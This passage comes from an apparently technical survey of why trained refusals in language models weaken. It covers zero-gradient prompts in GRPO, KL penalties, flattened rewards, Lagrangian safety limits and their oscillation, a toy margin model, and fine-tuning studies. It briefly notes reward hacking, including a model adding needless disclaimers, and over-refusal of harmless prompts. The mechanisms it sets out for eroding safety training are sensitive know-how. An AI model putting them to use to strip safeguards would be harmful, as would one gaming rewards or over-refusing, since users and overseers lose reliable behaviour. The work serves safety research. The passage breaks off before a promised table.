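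Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, and tested both versions of the model with 16 responses per problem. The version with delayed review retained fewer problems, and the gap widened as the delay grew. Noise would affect both versions alike, so the difference probably reflects real drift that an earlier review would have corrected.

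Qin and colleagues built a method around this result. Every fifth step, it replaces a tenth of the batch with problems from a queue of mastered ones, and it returns those on which performance has dropped to the queue. Reviews made up about 2% of training prompts, and the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25 with plain GRPO to 64.06. Raising the share of reviews to 10% lowered the score to 62.83. Reviewing mastered problems at random, without returning any to the queue when performance dropped, gave 62.40.

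In the web-search experiment, 40% of the prompts that later regained a signal were ones the model had once answered correctly every time. Coelho and colleagues attribute these returns to policy drift, but they used groups of four, and a prompt with a steady 95% success rate gets all correct answers in 81% of such groups. They found that groups of four produced about 23% more of these returns than groups of eight, as expected if noise caused some of them.

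*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 school maths problems through a GRPO run and found that success rates on individual problems changed substantially and did not move steadily in one direction. These results call for similar caution, because the count of reversals excludes only changes smaller than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 responses per measurement, that is one standard deviation of the noise for a problem the model solves half the time.

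Refusals may drift at a different rate from any of these. A long solution can go wrong at many points, whereas a refusal is largely settled in its first few words. This could make refusals more stable, or it could allow a small change in those words to remove the whole behaviour.

### What the KL penalty does for a satisfied refusal

When the reward gradient for a prompt is zero, the KL penalty is the only part of the GRPO loss that still contributes to the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 maths problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model close to the reference model and do little to improve it.

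Unlike the reward, this anchor can counter a weakening refusal before any sampled response fails. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled tokens, so it can respond to a drop in the probability of refusing from 99% to 90% even when all eight responses are refusals.

The KL penalty's response is weak, however. Suppose the probability of refusing, q, drops from 99% to 90%, so that its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), fall from 4.60 to 2.20. At that point, the expected reward increases with the log-odds at a rate of q(1 − q), while the KL penalty decreases at a rate of β · q(1 − q) · (4.60 − 2.20). The penalty's push towards refusing is therefore 2.4β times the reward's average push. With β = 0.001, as in the maths experiment, the penalty's push would be about one four-hundredth as strong as the reward's, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and makes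 the reward's push larger. The penalty acts every time the prompt is sampled, but rare failures would still contribute more on average, provided that the prompt came up often enough for them to appear.

The penalty also protects a refusal only if the reference model already refuses. If a developer uses GRPO for safety training and the starting model refuses half the time, the penalty pulls a newly learned refusal back towards 50%. When every response in a group is a refusal and gets the same reward, this pull is the only gradient. The penalty is unlikely to undo the refusal while the prompt stays in the data, because the best trade-off between reward and penalty puts the log-odds of refusing 1/β above the reference's, or 1,000 above when β = 0.001. But raising β to protect existing behaviour would also strengthen the pull towards whatever the reference did wrong.

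Dropping a prompt from the batch removes the penalty on that prompt, and setting β to zero removes it from the whole run. DAPO does both. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent methods also omit the penalty. Without it, a refusal learned before the run can weaken, and no other term can pull it back until a failure appears in a sample.

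Some methods instead keep the model close to a recent version of itself. *MCPO* (2026) reports that updates can substantially change a model's outputs on mastered prompts even though those prompts supply no training signal. It adds a penalty on these prompts when the model moves too far from its state at the previous gradient step. Zhang and Stratos also keep the model close to its previous version. Using a recent version as the reference limits how fast a refusal can erode but not how far, since many small steps can each stay within the limit. A fixed reference model that refuses would keep pulling the model back toward refusing.

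### Safety during reasoning-focused training

Reasoning runs often contain no harmful requests, which is situation (c), where the safety examples are absent. The KL penalty then applies only to the model's answers to maths or coding problems, so it constrains refusals only indirectly, through shared weights.

Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) that this kind of training leaves safety intact. They prove that the optimal model is exactly as safe as its reference model if task success is statistically independent of safety across the possible responses to a prompt. Harmful requests easily meet this condition when the reward is for maths, because every response to them gets the same reward. But the proof optimises the distribution of responses to each prompt separately. A real model cannot adjust its maths answers without changing weights that its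 refusals also use, so the proof leaves out the main way refusals would erode.

They also bound how much the safety rate can change when independence fails, based on how far the trained model's distribution moves from the reference's. When β is small, training concentrates the model on successful responses. If the reference succeeded half the time, the bound then allows any change in the safety rate, up to 100 percentage points.

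Their measurements are more informative. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on mathematics or code, and used a classifier to judge the responses. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all the models trained with reinforcement learning, and rose by 24.8 points across two models fine-tuned on written reasoning. But the reinforcement learning average combines chat models, which already refused most harmful requests, with models that refused far fewer and so had fewer refusals to lose. The table lists some of these models separately, using results from the largest test set (1,000 prompts).

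| Starting model and training | Harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7B maths model, reinforcement learning on maths | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B chat model, reinforcement learning on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 7B chat model, reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 32B chat model, reinforcement learning on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 32B chat model, fine-tuning on written reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
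| 32B chat model, fine-tuning on written reasoning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The 32B chat model became noticeably less safe on this set. Its rate rose 5.8 points, nearly four times the standard error if the two measurements are treated as independent. On the four smaller sets, its rate moved by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than fine-tuning, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when they stay closer to their starting point. However, the fine-tuned models also learned from different data, so the difference may not be due only to the training method.

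Cho and colleagues did not report over-refusal rates, so some of the changes could reflect a general shift in willingness to answer. Zero-variance filtering cannot explain the 32B model's losses, because its training data contained only maths problems, so there were no harmful requests to filter.

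## Rewards that flatten and safety constraints that go slack

GRPO compares responses with one another, and as a side effect it loses its training signal on prompts the model already refuses correctly. Some developers weaken the safety signal deliberately, because they want one training run to make a model both helpful and harmless. Once responses are harmless enough, their training shifts toward helpfulness. They either flatten the reward for harmlessness above some level, or set a limit on harm and reduce the weight on safety while the model stays within it.

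### Why designers want diminishing returns

The simplest way to train for two goals is to score each response with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and add the scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this. First, a high score on one goal can offset a very low score on the other. A response that scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness has the same total as one that scores 1 on each, so training favours neither. Second, raising harmlessness from 5 to 6 adds as much to the total as raising it from −3 to −2, although only the second response needed fixing.

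Rewards that keep rising also encourage reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. Reward models learn from a limited set of human comparisons, and their scores become unreliable on responses unlike the ones compared. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model on a plain sum of reward scores, it answered a question about hot dog toppings by adding that it was not a doctor, because disclaimers like this raised its harmlessness score.

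### The Inada Reward Transformation

Their alternative borrows from the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first units of a good are worth an enormous amount and each further unit is worth less. It changes a reward r as follows:

- β(r − τ), if r is at or below τ
- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), if r is above τ

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. The penalty factor β sets how steeply the reward drops for scores below τ, and the curvature γ sets how quickly the reward flattens for scores above it. When γ is 1, the second expression becomes ln(r − τ + 1), whose slope is 1/(r − τ + 1). The slope is about 1 just above the threshold and 1/5 four units above it.

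After a small search, Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. The response that scored 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness now gets 5 − 6 = −1, and the one that scored 1 on both gets 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69. But a large enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the harm. If the harmful response scored 9 for helpfulness, it would get 9 − 6 = 3 and score higher than the other.

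They tested this on Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, and used a larger Gemma model to compare its answers with those of a copy trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so it won about 34% of all of them and lost about 11%. They then removed each part of the transformation in turn.

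| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Ties | Helpfulness win rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| No flattening (γ = 0) | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |
| No extra penalty (β = 1) | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |

Removing the flattening lowered the average of the two win rates only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.625. The model became more helpful but less harmless, whereas it should have become more harmless if flattening makes a model trade safety for helpfulness.

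Removing the extra penalty had a much larger effect, making the model so evasive that it almost never won on helpfulness. This is hard to explain, because a smaller penalty for harm should make evasive answers less attractive. It may be another case of reward hacking, and the result could depend on the training run.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models further, so the experiment did not test whether flattening makes harmlessness easier to lose later.

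### Log-sigmoid and bounded rewards

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed transforming the reward r with a smooth curve, log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response that is just good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, adding the two transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the response is good in both respects.

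In one example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, a difference that people would hardly notice. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. In another example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and the other has chances of 45% and 99%. Training on raw rewards favours neither response, while training on transformed rewards favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8.

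A log-sigmoid reward can never exceed zero, which limits how far helpfulness can make up for harm. If a response has a 1% chance of being harmless enough, its chance of being good in both respects is at most 1%, however helpful it is.

The reference determines when the reward flattens. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. A plain refusal scores about the same as its reference, so the reward there still has half its maximum slope. When training has two goals, lowering the reference for one makes its reward flatten sooner and shifts training towards the other. In a test on helpfulness, using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than leaving the reward untransformed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reference set too low makes training saturate too early.

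With suitable references, models trained on transformed rewards beat those trained on raw rewards at every KL divergence from the starting model. They also produced fewer very low-scoring responses, as expected if training shifts effort to the examples that need improvement. Wang and colleagues had to weaken the KL penalty to reach the same KL divergence as with raw rewards, because a saturated reward stops pushing the model away from its starting point. This supports the view that a fading reward signal limits the model's drift, at least during the training run.

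Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper and a lower bound, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Very large rewards make it harder to train the critic, the network that estimates reward, which GRPO doesn't use. Reward hacking is also most likely at high scores. Their reward is σ(r − r_ref), which stays between 0 and 1.

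Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on general chat data and used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare it with the model before this training. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the raw reward had a length-corrected win rate of only 0.1%, even though its reward had kept rising. The win rate was 70.8% with the sigmoid reward and 47.6% with the log-sigmoid. These figures are from the end of training, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. The sigmoid also helped less under GRPO. They measured chat response quality and did not test refusals or later fine-tuning.

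### What the flattening leaves in place

The table gives the slope of each transformed reward at different distances from its threshold or reference.

| Distance | Inada (β = 2, γ = 1) | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Just above 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The log-sigmoid has the same slope as DPO's loss but affects refusals differently. DPO's weight fades on the comparison between a refusal and a harmful response, while a flattened reward mainly shrinks the differences between good responses. Suppose two refusals score 4 and 5 above the reference and a harmful response scores 4 below it. The log-sigmoid reduces the gap between the refusals from 1 to 0.011, but it reduces the gap between the first refusal and the harmful response only from 8 to 4. The Inada transformation increases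 the second gap from 8 to 9.6. If a refusal starts to fail and training samples the failure, the reward still provides a strong corrective signal.

The model may lose its comfortable margin of harmlessness. Suppose a firm refusal scores 4 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, while a partial answer scores 1 on each. The plain sum favours the refusal by 4 to 2, but applying the Inada transformation to harmlessness favours the partial answer by 1.69 to 1.61. Designers want this when the refusal was needlessly strict, but it also leaves the model closer to the threshold, so a smaller shift during later training would make its answers harmful.

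### A price on harm

Other methods set an explicit limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model, which gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. They limit the average cost because it is hard to guarantee that every response stays within the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also limit the average cost, in a method based on DPO.

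Training then maximises

average reward − λ · (average cost − limit),

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the limit. When the average cost is too high, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the model is within the limit, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still fail on individual prompts. If the limit is −3, a model whose responses have a cost of −5 on 95% of prompts and +15 on the other 5% meets it, with an average of −4. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors to this approach that require high confidence in meeting the limit or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

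Dai and colleagues applied their method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. Harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on their evaluation set. The third round mainly maintained harmlessness while improving helpfulness. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, and none matched the adjustable multiplier. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness.

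As the model solved most of the existing safety prompts, researchers attacked the latest version before the second and third rounds and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The low final rate therefore doesn't show how well refusals would hold if the safety constraint went slack and researchers added no new prompts.

### One cycle of slack and renewed pressure

Dai and colleagues update the multiplier by the rule

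ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit),

and divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the cost term's share of the weight is λ/(1 + λ). The example below uses the values from their third round, a starting multiplier of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.04. The path of the average cost is made up for illustration.

| Steps | Average cost relative to the limit | Multiplier at the end | Cost's share of the weight |
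|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 below | 1 | 50% |
| 1–100 | Stays 2 below | 0.11 | 10% |
| 101–150 | Rises to the limit | 0.09 | 8% |
| 151–200 | Rises to 2 above | 0.11 | 10% |
| 201–250 | Stays 2 above | 0.20 | 16% |
| 251–300 | Stays 2 above | 0.85 | 46% |

The multiplier keeps falling until the average cost crosses the limit, so the pressure for safety is weakest just as the violation begins. At step 200 the cost is 2 above the limit, but the multiplier has only returned to its value when the cost was 2 below. The multiplier takes another 100 steps to approach its starting value. In a real run, the rising multiplier would probably start to bring the cost down before then. If it were still high when the cost got back within the limit, it could push the cost well below the limit and start another cycle.

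Part of the delay comes from the extra λ in the update rule, which makes a small multiplier slow to recover. A simpler rule adds α · (average cost − limit) to λ and keeps λ from falling below zero. In this example, λ would reach zero after 13 steps of slack, but would also return to 1 within 13 steps if the average cost were 2 above the limit. Dai and colleagues estimate the cost with a moving average, which adds some further delay.

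*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids the delay with a fixed penalty on max(0, average cost − limit). The penalty applies at full strength as soon as the average cost exceeds the limit. Below the limit it is zero, so training no longer pushes for safety. This resembles the hinge loss, except that the threshold applies to an average over all responses.

### Oscillation in practice

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel found the same lag in simulated robots before anyone applied these methods to chat models. In their paper *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The standard rule responds to the accumulated violation, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Adding one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing damped the oscillation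 and greatly reduced violations.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the problem can arise even with one prompt and two possible responses. The more rewarding response is unsafe, and the model is allowed to give it at most 30% of the time. Standard updates kept oscillating around the solution, while updates that anticipate the next change converged to it. Many guarantees for the standard method apply only to an average over the whole run, but developers release the model from the end of the run, when it could be at a bad point in the cycle.

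They also trained Alpaca-7B with both kinds of update, and the standard one ended with worse safety scores. They had chosen large step sizes to make it unstable. The model's learning rate was about five times what Dai and colleagues used, and the multiplier's was about twelve times what they used in later rounds. The experiment shows that oscillation can leave a language model less safe, but not that oscillation is common at ordinary settings.

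*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO and gives the clearest example of training pressure returning when a safety behaviour gets worse. It trained a driving model with separate limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Early in the run, the drivable-area limit got most of the weight. At around 2,500 steps, the model was doing well on that limit but had become worse at avoiding collisions, and the collision multiplier rose sharply. The increase did not fully solve the problem. On ordinary test scenes, the final model avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% before reinforcement learning and a training target of 99%.

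In a simpler experiment, an agent had to cross a grid and could step on lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. As the multipliers adjusted, both kinds of violation rose towards the limit. Girgis and colleagues consider this desirable, because the agent uses the violations it is allowed. A chat model trained this way would tend to end up near its limit on harm, even if it could have been safer.

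### Flattening across objectives and across examples

DPO weights each preference pair separately, so if a refusal weakens, its pair regains weight in training whatever happens to the other pairs. The multiplier on a safety constraint applies to the whole safety objective, so it can miss a single failure. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests with a cost score of −5 each, then begins to answer one of them, with a score of +15. The average rises by only 0.02. If the average was 2 below the limit, the multiplier keeps falling, and the new failure counts for less with each update.

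The reward transformations fall between these cases. They give helpfulness priority once a response's safety score is high enough, but they act on each response separately, so a harmful response gets its full penalty even if the average safety score is excellent. The advantage of a multiplier is that when many refusals weaken together, it strengthens the training signal on all the safety prompts in the data, including those the model still handles safely.

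Separate multipliers could in principle combine the two. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single multiplier cannot guarantee safety in particular situations, and uses a network to assign a separate one to each situation. For a chat model, this would mean a multiplier for each kind of request. But the network also generalises between situations, which amplifies the oscillations.

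All of these corrections require someone to keep scoring responses for harm, so they stop when a customer fine-tunes the released model only on harmless data. The model may then cross its old limit sooner if the original training left it close to that limit.

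## What the missing gradient does when other training pushes back

The smaller a refusal's preference margin after training, the smaller the push needed to make it fail. The gradient from the safety examples raises this margin, while the other training data affects the same weights and may lower it. A single-variable model shows where these two effects balance under each kind of loss.

### A model with one margin

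Let m be the margin of one safety example, a refusal paired with a harmful response. Each training step changes it by

η · (w · g(m) − u).

Here η is the learning rate, g(m) is the weight the loss gives the example at its current margin, w is the example's share of training, and u is a constant downward pressure from other data. The reference model is neutral between the two responses and β is 1, so the relative margin equals m. The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and were not measured on a real model.

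The terms correspond to things that happen in training. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) notes that mixing safety pairs with helpfulness pairs amounts to a weighted sum of their DPO losses. A developer can therefore change w by changing the number of safety pairs or the weight on their loss.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* derives a counterpart to the pressure u by treating each response as a fixed list of features. If δ is the feature difference between the two responses in a pair, one DPO step on that pair raises its margin m in proportion to σ(−m) · |δ|². A step on another pair, with margin m₂ and feature difference δ₂, therefore changes m in proportion to σ(−m₂) · (δ·δ₂). When δ·δ₂ is negative, training on the other pair lowers the refusal's margin.

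### Where the margin settles

If w is 1 and u is 0.02, the margin stops moving when g(m) = 0.02. For DPO this means 1/(1 + e^m) = 0.02, so e^m = 49 and m = ln 49, or about 3.9. The margin rises below that point, where the safety gradient outweighs the pressure, and falls above it. A refusal whose margin starts at 5 therefore falls to about 3.9, even though its example stays in the data.

Without the pressure, the margin would keep growing and never come to rest.

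Wrong labels have the same effect as a constant pressure. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analysed a variant called conservative DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. It assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong, and its gradient weight is DPO's weight minus ε. A pressure of 0.02 therefore has the same effect on the margin as an assumed error rate of 2%. The log-odds of a label that is right 98% of the time is ln 49.

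The table gives the resting margin for each loss. Its third column shows how often the model would give the harmful response if the two responses in the pair were the only ones possible. The last column shows how long the margin would take to reach zero if the example then disappeared from training and the margin fell by 0.01 per step.

| Loss | Resting margin | Harmful response | Steps to zero after removal |
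|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.9 | 2% | 390 |
| Focalized | 1.4 | 19% | 140 |
| Hinge, threshold 1 | 1 | 27% | 100 |
| Hinge, threshold 5 | 5 | 0.7% | 500 |
| Squared, target 1 | 0.99 | 27% | 99 |

The focalized loss settles at a lower margin than DPO because its weight drops to 0.02 much earlier. *Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient of this kind of loss for any exponent on the fading factor. In the one-variable model, the resting margin is 3.9 with an exponent of 0, which is ordinary DPO, and falls to 2.2 with an exponent of 1 and 1.4 with an exponent of 2.

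With a hinge loss, the margin hovers around the threshold. Just above the threshold, the other training lowers the margin by 0.02η per step. Once the margin falls below it, a single step raises it by 0.98η, which takes about 49 steps to undo. A hinge loss with a high threshold holds the refusal at a larger margin than DPO does, even though the hinge gradient is zero on satisfied examples.

Letting the margin settle at a low value may benefit other behaviour. Peng and colleagues found that training too hard on pairs the model already fitted well led to overfitting, which they reduced with a weight that shrinks as the model improves. They did not use the focalized weight directly because it made training unstable.

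Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, has the opposite effect. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight, so a pair the model already ranks correctly always keeps some gradient. With ε = 0.02, the weight never falls below 0.0208, which is slightly more than the opposing pressure in this example, so the margin keeps growing.

Robust DPO could therefore serve as the non-fading loss in a comparison of how well refusals last. In a test on film reviews in which 40% of the labels were wrong, the model's reviews had a mean reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, against 0.88 with ordinary DPO. But the wrongly labelled pairs in that test opposed robust DPO's constant push. Refusal data with reliable labels would oppose it much less, and the model might drift a long way from its starting point.

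### A lower margin or no hold at all

Removing the example sets w to zero, and the margin then never settles, whichever loss is used. With η = 0.5 and u = 0.02, the margin falls by 0.01 at every step, so a margin of 5 reaches zero after 500 steps and keeps falling.

Attenuation lowers the margin at which training holds a behaviour, whereas removal ends the holding, whichever loss the developer used.

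Keeping safety examples as a very small share of training can have the same result as removing them. DPO's resting margin is ln(w/u − 1), which is 3.2 when w is 0.5 and 0.4 when w is 0.05. At w = 0.03 it is −0.7, so the model settles where it prefers the harmful response. At w = 0.02 or below there is no resting point. With a hinge loss there is less warning, because the margin stays at the threshold until w drops below u, and then the loss can't hold it at any level. A developer who adds a handful of refusals to a large coding dataset may therefore get little protection from them.

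The original loss still sets the starting margin, so in the table the refusal trained with DPO lasts nearly three times as long as the one trained with the focalized loss. Neither would last through 1,000 steps of constant pressure from later training. The model assumes that later training lowers every margin at the same rate, so it cannot show whether a large margin makes a refusal more durable.

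### Pressure that fades, grows or comes in bursts

In real training, the pressure from other data would often fade, because a model gets smaller gradients from coding exercises as it learns them, just as it does from refusals it has mastered. A larger margin can then prevent failure instead of only delaying it, as it would under constant pressure. Suppose the margin falls by 0.01 in the first step, and each later fall is 0.5% smaller than the one before. The margin can then never fall by more than 2 in total. A refusal that started with a margin of 3.9 would end at 1.9, and one that started at 1.4 would end at −0.6.

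The pressure might also start near zero and grow. Refusals seem to depend on relatively few directions among a model's billions of weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a random change to the weights would affect those directions. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, about one seven-millionth of the squared length of the change would lie along them. By this calculation, harmless fine-tuning should leave refusals almost untouched.

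Springer and colleagues argue that this reassurance holds only at the start of training. The gradient of the new task changes as the weights change, and the curvature of its loss can turn training towards the directions that matter for safety. Under their assumptions, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. If it grew exactly as the fourth power, a safety test halfway through a run would show only a sixteenth of the final damage.

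The fourth-power law applies early in training and depends on strong assumptions, mainly that the original model is already optimal for the safety behaviour. At an exact optimum, a small change in any direction does almost no damage at first, so part of the slow start comes from the assumption. Springer and colleagues say their results also hold under weaker conditions. A refusal that attenuation has left with a modest margin is probably not at such an optimum, and could weaken from the first step.

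Some training examples also put more pressure on safety behaviours than others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) searched Tülu 3's training data for examples whose gradients resembled those of unsafe responses. Removing the closest 20% and training on the rest lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised text to a harmful request, by up to 22%. Using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked less well, which suggests that many of the damaging examples look harmless.

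If a fifth of the data supplied all the pressure, well-shuffled batches would spread it out, and a constant u might be a fair approximation. But developers often train on one kind of data at a time. If that fifth came in a single block, u would be 0.1 during it, and DPO's resting margin would drop from 3.9 to ln 9, or 2.2. If the block were long enough, the margin would approach that level before recovering.

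### How one refusal can protect another

In the one-variable model, only a refusal's own training example protects it. In practice, training a model to refuse one harmful request can also strengthen its refusals of others. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) compared the gradient from a single refusal example with the average gradient from a whole safety dataset and found that the two had very similar directions in every model tested. It concludes that one general example can supply most of the corrective signal.

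The one-variable model can include this effect. Suppose a developer keeps one refusal in the data and removes another, and any step that adds 1 to the kept refusal's margin adds c to the removed one's. When the kept refusal's margin stops changing, its gradient exactly balances the pressure. The removed refusal gets a fraction c of that gradient's effect, so its margin falls at (1 − c) times the rate it would without the kept refusal. If c is 0.9, a margin of 5 lasts 5,000 steps instead of 500.

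Losing a single example therefore matters much less, as long as a similar one stays in the data. This doesn't help the customer who trains only on programming exercises, because that data contains no refusals. Refusals of requests unlike those in the safety data would also get less protection, since c would be lower for them. *Safety at One Shot* used general refusal examples, and its overlap measure compares directions, not the size of the effect on each kind of request.

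The protection can also spread too far. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that gradients from harmful requests strongly resemble one another. They also resemble the gradients for refusing harmless but alarming-looking prompts more than the gradients for answering them. A training step that strengthens the refusal of a harmful request can therefore make the model refuse harmless ones too.

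### Margins and generated refusals

A margin of 3.9 corresponds to a 2% failure rate only if the model has to choose between the two stored responses. Suppose the stored refusal has a probability of 1% and the stored harmful response a probability of 0.02%. The margin is still 3.9, but almost 99% of the probability belongs to other text, which could be differently worded refusals or other sets of instructions.

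The margin can widen even as the probabilities of both responses fall. It can also shrink harmlessly, since a model could start wording its refusals differently from the one in a stored pair and still refuse just as often.

The neutral reference is another simplification. DPO measures its margin relative to the reference model, so the margin can be zero while the model still clearly prefers one of the two responses. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that, after DPO, ranking two responses by relative reward agreed with ranking them by likelihood only about half the time. The 500 steps in the example therefore measure the loss of a training margin and do not predict when a chat model will start giving harmful answers.

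### Halving the loss on harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this model. They wanted to reduce over-refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless requests that look alarming, also with helpful answers. In some runs they scaled down the loss on the harmful requests and left everything else unchanged.

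They tested safety on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and on STL, their name for a collection of 516 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. The last column shows average compliance across their five tests of harmless prompts.

| Weight on harmful loss | JailbreakBench safety | STL safety | Compliance on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.998 | 62% |
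| 1 | 0.96 | 0.979 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.936 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.878 | 88% |

Halving the weight cut the JailbreakBench score from 0.96 to 0.86 and the STL score from 0.98 to 0.88. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain this, because five repeat runs at full weight had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point on each test. In return, the model's compliance on harmless prompts rose by only about two points.

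Chen and colleagues got almost the same compliance, 87%, without down-weighting the loss on harmful prompts. They removed the component along the main refusal directions from the gradients of the alarming-looking prompts, and the safety scores were 0.95 and 0.98. Changing these gradients worked much better than down-weighting the harmful loss.

The result supports the idea that refusals need continued training while other training acts on the same weights. The original model already refused almost every test prompt, so it probably got most of the 200 harmful examples right from the start. Their gradients still mattered, because the model refused less often when those gradients counted for less.

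The drop was also larger than the one-variable model predicts. If refusing and complying were the only options, the resting failure rate would be u/w, and halving w would double it. The scores imply that failures rose from 4 to 14 on JailbreakBench and from 11 to 63 on STL, possibly because the model always chose its most probable next token. A small shift in probabilities can then turn a refusal into compliance every time, and many prompts may have been close to the point where that happens. The test prompts also differed from the training prompts, and five passes through 500 examples may not have been enough for the margins to settle.

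The experiment is only indirect evidence about attenuation. Chen and colleagues reduced the harmful loss by the same factor whether the model was refusing firmly or had begun to comply, whereas attenuation reduces the gradient on a firm refusal and restores it as the refusal weakens. In the one-variable model, a DPO pair whose margin has fallen to zero has a weight of 0.5. Halving its loss cuts that weight to 0.25 when the refusal most needs correcting. A uniform cut could therefore do more damage than attenuation that removes the same amount of gradient from firm refusals.

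All the runs used the ordinary supervised loss, which fades as the model becomes confident. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of a fading signal and did not test a loss that stays strong on examples the model already gets right. The other training data may also have pushed unusually hard against refusals, because a fifth of the examples taught the model to answer requests that look dangerous. Chen and colleagues kept harmful examples in every mixture and did not fine-tune the resulting models on anything else, so their scores do not measure how long the remaining refusals would last in further training without those examples.

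## How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how well refusals survive training on data with no harmful requests. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each run went through its data once.

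They then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5, the most harmful.

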